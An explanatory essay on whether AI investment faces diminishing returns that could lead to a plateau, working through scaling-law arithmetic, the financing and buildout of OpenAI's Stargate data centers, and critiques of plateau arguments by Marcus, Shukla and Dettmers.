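# Will AI plateau because investment brings diminishing returns? What Stargate and other large projects show

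## What diminishing returns and a plateau would mean for AI

Large language models are the neural networks behind AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn by predicting the next fragment of text across trillions of examples. Since about 2020, the companies that build them have found that larger models, trained on more text with more computation, predict better and can do more. So these companies and their suppliers have committed trillions of dollars to data centers, which house the specialized chips used to train and run models. The best-known project is Stargate, OpenAI's program with Oracle and other partners. OpenAI added 4.5 gigawatts of planned capacity to it in a single announcement in July 2025.

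People draw different conclusions from spending on this scale. Some think that if each advance costs this much, progress must soon level off. Others think companies would not spend this much unless the advances were still worth the money. Still others think the spending is weak evidence about returns, because no company dares to stop while its rivals continue.

Diminishing returns means that each additional unit of input adds less output than the one before, though output still rises. A farmer who doubles the fertilizer on a field and harvests only a tenth more wheat has met diminishing returns. A plateau is a lasting period in which the capability of the best AI systems hardly improves. People who predict that AI progress will level off often confuse the two.

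OpenAI's models show that AI can keep improving despite diminishing returns. According to *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was clearly better than its predecessor. But Forethought notes that in most fields people would hope for a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would see a constant need for such increases as a bad sign. It concludes that AI progress has been impressive per year but unimpressive per unit of resources.

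### From dollars to revenue

Investment turns into a return through four steps. Money buys compute, the calculation used to make or run a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute lowers the model's prediction error, lower error makes the model more capable, and the firm earns revenue from that capability. Hao and Merrill (2026) build a similar economic model of an AI firm in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, and they regard the link from a better model to higher demand as the hard one to specify.

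Returns can diminish at one step and grow at another, so a bad number at one step does not settle the whole chain.

The step from dollars to compute is the easiest to price. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the capital cost of Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle data center at $35 billion, for computing power equal to roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, including the building and power equipment. Accountants call such spending on long-lived assets capital expenditure, and they call the cash from operations left after it free cash flow.

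The company that trains a model often doesn't pay to build the data center. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it, largely from hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta). They do much of this renting through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy capacity in future years. The developer often has to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

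### Training compute and inference compute

Developers use training compute to make a model and inference compute to run the finished model, whether to serve customers or to carry out long reasoning.

A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token that passes through a model. Training also requires a second pass, backward through the network, which takes about twice as much computation. So training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and inference takes about 2.

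Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Training it took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and running it takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The total compute used for inference would therefore exceed the compute used for training after 4.2 trillion tokens, three times the amount of training text. By the same arithmetic, the multiple is three for a model of any size.

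A developer that expects many users therefore has a reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter for Chinchilla and about 1,875 for Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. With the same training compute, a larger model trained on less text would have reached a lower error than this LLaMA-3 model, but it would have cost more to run.

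Inference compute can make models more capable as well as serve customers. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more computation on intermediate steps before it answers. They credit the technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

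The same data center can handle both training and inference. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* advertises the "fungibility" of its Fairwater data centers between the two, and OpenAI reported running early training and inference workloads at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas. Owners can also rent capacity to other AI developers. In a filing excerpted by Willison (2026), SpaceX stated that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II while renting capacity there and at Colossus to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

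Developers cannot always switch computing capacity from serving customers to training or research. Training one model across hundreds of thousands of chips requires very fast links between them, because a delay anywhere leaves the other chips idle, so a site without such links cannot simply switch to training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company sells a developer's model on its own servers, the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research.

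Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. It also estimates that final training runs, which produce the models OpenAI releases, made up only 9.6% of the company's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The return on a new data center therefore depends on several uses. If larger training runs stopped being worth the money, its owner could still rent it out or run existing models on it.

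### What compute does to prediction error

Researchers have measured the second step, from compute to error, more closely than the others. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and compute. This error, called the loss, is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law, so multiplying an input such as parameters or compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by 5%. With the best use of a compute budget, ten times the compute cut it by about 11%, and at that rate halving the loss takes a million times the compute. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude. They saw no bend in it, though they added that it "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss".

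Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is not always predictable. Its fitted value is 1.69. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B (406.4 and 410.7) scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β (0.34 and 0.28) determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Their sum is the reducible loss, the part that more parameters and data can remove.

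Suppose a developer has ten times the compute. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so the developer must divide the increase between a larger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by writing D in terms of N and the compute budget, then finding the N that minimizes the loss. With these exponents, the best split is 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. Both terms of the reducible loss then shrink by the same factor, because 2.8^0.34 and 3.5^0.28 are both about 1.42, so the reducible loss falls by 30%. In general, it scales as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β), here −0.154.

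The exponents are less certain than the printed decimals suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 and a higher floor, 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. On the new numbers tenfold compute cuts reducible loss by 34%. Hao and Merrill also list 2026 estimates by Merrill and colleagues for three other families of models, and those are lower. Each pair of exponents implies a rate of return:

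| Estimate | α | β | Cut in reducible loss from tenfold compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30% | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 34% | about 50 times |
| Merrill and colleagues, family 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 23% | about 430 times |
| Merrill and colleagues, family 2 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 23% | about 480 times |
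| Merrill and colleagues, family 3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 21% | about 960 times |

In every row of the table, equal proportional gains require exponentially growing input. At the most favorable rate, a developer needs 10, then 100, then 1,000 times the original compute to cut the reducible loss by a third three times in succession.

The returns look worse in absolute terms. By the re-estimated formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which 0.157 is reducible. The first tenfold increase in compute removes 0.053 of that, the next 0.035 and the one after 0.023. A second gain as large as the first would require a further increase of about 50 times, instead of ten, and a third would be impossible because it would take the loss below the formula's minimum.

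The formula therefore implies diminishing returns but no plateau at any finite amount of compute. Applying it to larger runs is still extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original data well but predicts larger runs less accurately, and that the errors grow as the difference in compute between those runs and the original data increases.

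Better algorithms are also a source of input, alongside money. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters and about a quarter of the training text, and beat it by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This was a gain in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields. Forethought, using Epoch AI's estimates from before 2025, calculates that compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows about twelvefold. It adds that algorithmic improvements have lowered the cost of each level of quality without changing how steeply the cost rises from one level to the next.

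### From error to capability, and from capability to revenue

A third off the reducible loss is hard to interpret on its own. What can the model do that it could not do before?

The evidence on whether lower loss makes models more capable is mixed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes and training methods and found that their benchmark results fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. This supports a link between loss and capability, but the models were too small to solve the harder benchmarks. For those, the researchers scored how well a model predicted the correct answer, which is itself a kind of loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also found a curve for every task, as long as the training text stayed the same, but the shape varied wildly between tasks and was not always predictable. A small drop in loss may therefore improve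 results a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

On long tasks, small gains in accuracy can be worth a lot. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) consider a task of many steps in which a single error means failure. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes H steps with probability p^H, so the length at which it succeeds half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p). Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, increases that length from 69 steps to 693.

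The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption and found it false. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger size did not fix this, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected. Larger models did stay accurate for more turns, and the benefit did not seem to shrink with size. This last result is only suggestive, because the study included at most four sizes per family.

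Revenue is even harder to predict. In Hao and Merrill's model, each customer pays only when the AI is good enough for that customer's work, so the payoff from a better model depends on how many customers need AI slightly better than today's, which scaling laws don't tell us. Hao and Merrill also assume that what customers will pay rises at most in proportion to quality. Forethought leaves open the possibility that revenue could grow faster than the resources used to produce it, in which case a few companies would each invest as much as they could.

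If, under the scaling law, ten times as much compute removes a third of the reducible loss, and the price of compute stays the same, then that improvement has to bring in ten times the revenue for income to keep pace with spending. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce the revenue needed.

### What would count as a plateau

Evidence for a plateau has to come from how the best models perform, over several years, on tasks that leave room for improvement. The clearest evidence would be a series of new frontier models, each with far more effective compute than the last, that kept failing at the same tasks as their predecessors. It would also count if the longest task that models can finish stopped getting longer. A very large training run could give an early warning if its loss came out well above the level extrapolated from smaller runs and stayed there after engineers had ruled out faults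 in the data and code. That would not be enough to show a plateau, because capability might keep rising by other routes, such as inference-time scaling.

Several things that sound like a plateau can happen when gains have only become more expensive. A training run can cost ten times as much as the last one and reduce the loss by less, as the formula predicts. Scores on a benchmark can flatten because models already answer nearly all of its questions correctly. A developer can lose money or cancel a data center while its models keep improving, which would point to trouble turning capability into revenue or trouble borrowing.

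Diminishing returns and a plateau can be linked through funding. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under the re-estimated scaling law, that growth alone removes about a quarter of the reducible loss each year. If investors lost patience and compute grew more slowly, the yearly reduction would shrink even though the law had not changed. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 slows or plateaus because of bottlenecks in data and energy. They consider it equally possible that progress continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

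## What Stargate is and how far it has got

OpenAI and Microsoft first used the name Stargate in 2024, for a supercomputer they expected to cost $100 billion. On January 21, 2025, President Trump presented a larger project of the same name, with different backers, at the White House. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch the partners called the $500 billion a goal.

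Four investors were to supply the equity, meaning the owners' own money: OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI would each put in $19 billion for a 40% stake, and Oracle and MGX $7 billion each. That adds up to $52 billion, about a tenth of the total, so most of the money would have to come from lenders and outside investors. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said the partners did not have the funds, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied.

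Musk had a point about the joint venture. In August 2025 Bloomberg News reported that it had not started work and had raised none of the $500 billion. But by then other companies had been paying for the construction of data centers in Abilene, Texas, for almost a year. The developer Crusoe and two investment firms were building the site and leasing it to Oracle, and JPMorgan Chase had agreed to lend $2.3 billion toward it. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

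OpenAI expanded the program through deals of this kind. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle on 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for more than $300 billion over five years, according to SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025). That September the partners announced five more sites. Oracle would develop three of them, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwestern location later identified as Wisconsin. SoftBank and OpenAI would develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. Together with Abilene and some capacity from the cloud company CoreWeave, the plans came to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. In October a Michigan site raised the totals to more than 8 gigawatts and $450 billion, according to Techzine's *OpenAI and Oracle aim for 1 gigawatt+ Stargate data center*.

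By 2026 Stargate had become a catchall brand for OpenAI's data center plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

The measure of progress also changed. The January 2025 announcement gave a dollar figure but no target in gigawatts. By September the partners were describing Stargate as a commitment to $500 billion and 10 gigawatts. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) said the 10-gigawatt goal had been met, years before the 2029 deadline, but did not say how much of the $500 billion had been spent. OpenAI had met the goal by signing contracts, and most of the data centers did not exist yet.

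### Contracts and cancellations in 2026

OpenAI signed more than 3 of those 10 gigawatts in the 90 days before its April statement. Amazon accounted for 2 of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $110 billion funding round in which Amazon invested $50 billion alongside Nvidia and SoftBank. Some of the companies that sell OpenAI computing capacity are therefore also helping to fund its purchases.

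In the same months OpenAI withdrew from several projects. In March it dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, lists financing difficulties, power delays and changes in OpenAI's demand forecasts. Winter weather had also knocked out the site's liquid cooling for several days, which damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. OpenAI said it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. The developer soon found a customer for the adjacent 900-megawatt site when Microsoft took it over. OpenAI also paused a British project because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

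Other plans had never reached the contract stage. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent for a site of up to 500 megawatts in Argentine Patagonia, at a cost of up to $25 billion. As of May 2026, Argentina's Economy Ministry had received no formal application for the incentives it offers to large investors.

Two much larger projects followed that summer. In July OpenAI announced Project Camellia in Effingham County, Georgia, the first site where it leads the design and development. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) says the site is due to receive 3.2 gigawatts of power in phases between 2028 and 2032, and that the financing and operating model are still undecided.

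In August OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium plant. The developer is SB Energy, a SoftBank company that is also building the Milam County site. OpenAI invested $500 million in SB Energy in January, CNA reported. The campus will have about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, according to OpenAI (2026), with the first 0.8 gigawatts due in 2028 and construction continuing through 2032. The 10 gigawatts reported in headlines is the new power supply.

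OpenAI will start paying for each part of the Ohio campus only when SB Energy completes it, and the project still depends on permits and financing. Nvidia, which will supply the chips, is making the financing easier to get. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia has agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant can be found. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up the lost value, up to $105 billion.

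### What OpenAI expects to spend on compute

OpenAI has repeatedly changed its spending projections. Altman once spoke of spending $1.4 trillion on computing capacity, which alarmed investors. The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, then reassured them that the company planned to spend $600 billion through 2030, according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The latest projection is about $750 billion, an increase due to new agreements with cloud providers, according to the same report. Friar had told colleagues she worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough.

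In September, the Financial Times reported a higher figure from a company presentation it had seen, $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). That is slightly more than the $840 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects over the period. It is also 43% above the earlier $600 billion, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the earlier number covered "compute" and the later one "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the gap may come from the change in definition. The presentation dates from July, the same month as the $750 billion projection, which makes it more likely that the two figures cover different things.

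### What a gigawatt costs and holds

Companies measure data centers in gigawatts because electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is more than San Diego uses on average, which is about 0.8 gigawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Some figures count only IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, while others include cooling and losses. The difference can be large. In Ohio, the two measures give 8 and 10 gigawatts. Announcements often don't specify which measure they use.

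Abilene gives the best idea of the cost because much of it is already built. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates its capital cost at $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. The buildings are the cheaper part. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts a typical building without chips at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, and quotes Crusoe's chief executive giving a much higher figure for his company's sites, which have their own gas plants. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development* cites a New York Times estimate of up to $500 billion for the Ohio campus.

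| What the figure covers | Cost per gigawatt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typical building without chips | $9–11 billion | Cleanview |
| Crusoe's data centers with their gas plants | $19.2 billion | Cleanview |
| Abilene, total capital cost | about $38 billion | Epoch AI |
| Stargate's original commitment ($500 billion, 10 gigawatts) | $50 billion | SoftBank Group |
| Ohio campus, highest estimate, per gigawatt of IT power | about $62 billion | Nelson |

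eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center* (2026) reports that the full cost of the Georgia project could exceed $30 billion. Based on the figures in the table, that is enough for the buildings of a 3.2-gigawatt data center but nowhere near enough for the chips, so a working data center there would cost several times more.

Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site has the computing power of 1.02 million H100 chips, or about 1.24 million per gigawatt. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, the whole site could perform in about 25 minutes as many operations as it took to train Chinchilla.

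Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. For Shackelford County, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects the equivalent of 4.2 million H100s in 2 gigawatts, about 70% more per gigawatt than at Abilene. Computing can therefore get cheaper when the cost of a gigawatt rises. Even if a gigawatt at Shackelford cost $60 billion, near the top of the range in the table, each H100 equivalent would cost about $29,000, compared with about $31,000 at Abilene.

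### How much is running

The gigawatts in Stargate announcements can refer to targets, contracted capacity or operating capacity. Under a contract, a supplier has agreed to provide the capacity but may not have started building it. Only operating capacity can be used to train models or answer users. In April 2026, Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) reported OpenAI's overall target and the company's estimate of the compute it already had from all suppliers.

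| Stage | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Announced | 30 gigawatts worldwide by 2030 |
| Contracted | More than 10 gigawatts in the US in April 2026; roughly 18 with the Ohio lease |
| Under construction | About 4.5 gigawatts at Shackelford County and in New Mexico, plus other sites |
| Operating | 0.82 gigawatts at Abilene in November 2026; about 1.9 gigawatts from all of OpenAI's suppliers in 2025 |

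The contracted total includes Ohio on the assumption that OpenAI had not already counted it in April. It leaves out Georgia, where OpenAI has arranged the electricity but not yet chosen a company to build and operate the data center. The construction figure uses the planned power supply for New Mexico, 2.45 gigawatts, so it overstates the power that will reach the chips there. Even allowing generously for such differences, Abilene is only about a twentieth of what OpenAI has contracted.

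Finishing all 30 gigawatts at the prices above would cost between $1.1 trillion and $1.9 trillion, well over the $856 billion that OpenAI expects to spend by 2030. The two figures can be consistent because OpenAI rents most of its capacity. Its partners pay for construction upfront, and OpenAI pays them back over the course of a contract.

Whether the contracted sites open on time depends heavily on electricity. A new grid connection can take years, so OpenAI's partners decided to build their own power plants. With this approach, Crusoe had the first two buildings at Abilene running 12 months after construction began, faster than any other project Cleanview has measured, but the next two fell behind. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that four of the eight buildings were operating, whereas Cleanview found the third and fourth still offline in June, three months after their planned completion.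 Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, which uses the ordinary grid, passed 1 gigawatt in March, and by Cleanview's count it then had five times Abilene's capacity.

Abilene has since caught up a good deal. In November Epoch AI ranked it third among operating AI data centers, behind New Carlisle and Colossus 2. According to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*, Oracle says the campus is nearly complete and that, after raising another $20 billion, it has arranged all the financing for its OpenAI contract.

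The next sites are at an earlier stage. Shackelford County had no operating capacity in April, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 2 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Oracle now expects to hand over the first racks of chips there within weeks. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in November the state approved 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2.6 gigawatts, enough to meet the campus's needs. An earlier permit had covered less than half of them. New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to the Stargate site in that state in March, but work there has continued. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have computing power equivalent to 5.1 million H100s by late 2028, five times what Abilene has now.

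### Training models or serving users

OpenAI has consistently described Stargate as serving both training and inference. It trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, and Oracle has said that GPT-6 Astra was trained there too. OpenAI said the Ohio lease was for its long-term needs for "frontier training and growing demand for our products". Some purchases are more specific, such as the February agreement with Nvidia for inference compute.

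In its April statement, OpenAI also argued that each use supports the other, because better models attract more users, whose payments fund more compute. It did not say how much of Stargate's capacity would go to each. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devoted about half of its compute to inference in 2025, but this is only a rough guide to Stargate because it covers all of the company's suppliers and predates most of the new sites.

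## The case that returns will run out

People who expect AI to plateau usually argue that capability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Steady progress therefore requires compute to grow exponentially, but budgets, chips and the supply of training text cannot grow exponentially for long. They conclude that progress will stall when the money stops growing.

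An online essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates what these steps would cost. The compute of the largest training systems is growing 3.55-fold a year, largely because developers keep spending more. Keeping up that pace would take a $140 billion system in 2028 and a $770 billion one by 2030. The author considers the first just about plausible and the second probably unaffordable, unless AI gains important new abilities by then. Once spending levels off, compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years. Under the re-estimated scaling law, the yearly cut in reducible loss would fall from about 20% to about 6%, not counting better algorithms.

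The 2028 system would cost four and a half times as much as Stargate's Abilene site. The 2030 system would cost more than the $500 billion first promised for all of Stargate, and about 90% of the $856 billion that OpenAI expects to spend by 2030. If those prices are right, the industry can afford only a few more steps up in scale. But about half of OpenAI's compute goes to inference, so Stargate's budget is not directly comparable to the cost of a training run.

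An earlier version of the argument was half right. When *On AI and Compute* was written, before GPT-3, the compute used in the largest AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing nearly elevenfold a year, mostly because companies were spending more. Drawing on calculations by Ryan Carey, the essay concluded that even companies the size of Google and Amazon could not keep that up for more than about two and a half years. Growth did slow but has continued, at about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020.

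### Marcus and the bet on scale

A month after Stargate's launch, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, criticized it in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). He argued that the project, like the half trillion dollars already invested in AI, rested largely on the premise that more data and chips would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. He pointed out that scaling laws are observations and may stop holding. He compared them to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. Scaling laws also describe how well a model predicts words, which Marcus does not consider the same as understanding.

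Marcus's main example was xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2. When he tried it, it invented an earthquake and could not label the parts of a bicycle. His objection goes beyond logarithmic returns. He thinks some failures, such as made-up facts and absurd reasoning, have persisted through every increase in scale and that more scale will not remove them.

In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus defined scaling as adding data and compute without fundamental changes to a model's design. In 2025 he accepted that giving models more time to reason would help for a while. But he noted that developers were demonstrating this mostly in mathematics and coding, where they can generate large amounts of verified training data, and he doubted it would work as well elsewhere.

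Progress in mathematics has since gone well past the "mild improvements" Marcus saw then. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. The proof does not refute Marcus, because he had made an exception for mathematics. But he has underestimated new systems before. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he conceded that his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research would work.

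In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that even correct solutions to open mathematical problems do not show general intelligence, which requires reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. They may be right, but this has little bearing on whether AI will plateau, because a system can fall short of general intelligence and still improve every year.

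In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) counts three times since 2022 that commentators have said AI progress was hitting a wall: in Marcus's essay, a year before GPT-4; in late 2024, after reports that larger models were disappointing; and when GPT-5 underwhelmed users. Lovely explains that each new method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, but progress has continued because researchers have usually found another method by then. The first reasoning models, for example, appeared at roughly the same time as the 2024 claim.

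This is a serious problem for the first step of the plateau argument, because the logarithm describes what happens when developers add compute to a given method. But the next method may not arrive in time, and Lovely himself accepts that the process cannot go on forever.

### What the MMLU-Pro study measured

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) estimated how much returns are shrinking. He plotted models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, against their training compute. He drew an S-shaped curve through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. The curve reaches 90%, which Shukla treats as a stand-in for AGI, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and levels off near 95%. Shukla reports that ten times the compute now raises scores by only 1 to 2 percentage points, and concludes that scale alone is no longer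 the path to AGI.

There are several problems with the fit:

- One of the two anchors looks misplaced. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times Shukla's figure. The other anchor is a guess, since Anthropic does not publish its training compute.
- Shukla takes 0.34 as the rate at which loss falls with compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 0.34 is the exponent for model size, and the one for compute is about 0.15. That lies well outside the study's uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. Too high an exponent tends to make the curve flatten too early.
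- The headline does not match the study's other figures, which give 12 points per tenfold increase at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. A rate of 1 to 2 points applies only to part of that range.

Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence of a plateau, because a score that cannot exceed 100% has to flatten near the top. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute doubles a model's odds of answering a question correctly. A model that starts at 50% then scores 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The gain per step shrinks from 17 points to 3, although the odds double each time. Faulty questions can lower the maximum score, because graders may mark a correct answer wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in common benchmarks at rates from 2% to 42%.

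Newer models have improved faster than the headline rate of 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase in compute. In independent tests, Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) gives 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, released about a year later. At that rate, the gain would have taken between 170 and 29,000 times the compute, and no developer has scaled up nearly that fast. Seven models now score above 90%, Shukla's threshold for AGI, including the inexpensive Gemini 3.8 Flash. None has passed the predicted ceiling of 95%, but Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.

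Gains between the same models are larger on harder tests. From Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Claude Fable 5 in June, the MMLU-Pro score rose by 2.4 points. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose by 11.4 points, from 53.1% to 64.5%, according to the developer's figures in AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Someone who expects a plateau can reply that further gains also take more and more compute on measures without a 100% cap. Prediction error is the clearest case, since each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss. Reasoning models show a similar pattern. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics exam rose by roughly equal amounts each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. *The Great Intelligence Plateau*, an essay from 2026, argues that reasoning moves the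 cost from training a model to running it.

Grok 2 and Grok 3 allow a rough check on returns to compute, at scores well below the benchmark's ceiling. In Vals AI's tests, Grok 2 scored 75.5% on MMLU-Pro and Grok 3, which used 15 times the compute, scored 80.0%. That is a gain of just under 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, which fits the view that scale has become an expensive way to improve. But Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model that reasons before answering, scored 81.4%. There is good evidence for diminishing returns to compute, but not for the claim that capability depends on compute alone.

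### Whether chips can keep improving

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, bases his case on hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he objects to treating AI progress as an abstract trend because computation is physical, and chips have to move data as well as calculate with it. Nearly all computers keep memory and processor apart, and moving data between them takes time and energy. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. A faster processor helps little if data reaches it too slowly. In a debate summarized in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers claimed that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, will no longer improve meaningfully.

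To see how much that would matter, it helps to split compute into its parts. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* uses this formula:

compute = training time × number of cores × peak speed × utilization rate

Cores are the units on a chip that do the calculating, and the utilization rate is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Dettmers's argument is mostly about peak speed. Stargate raises the number of cores by buying more chips.

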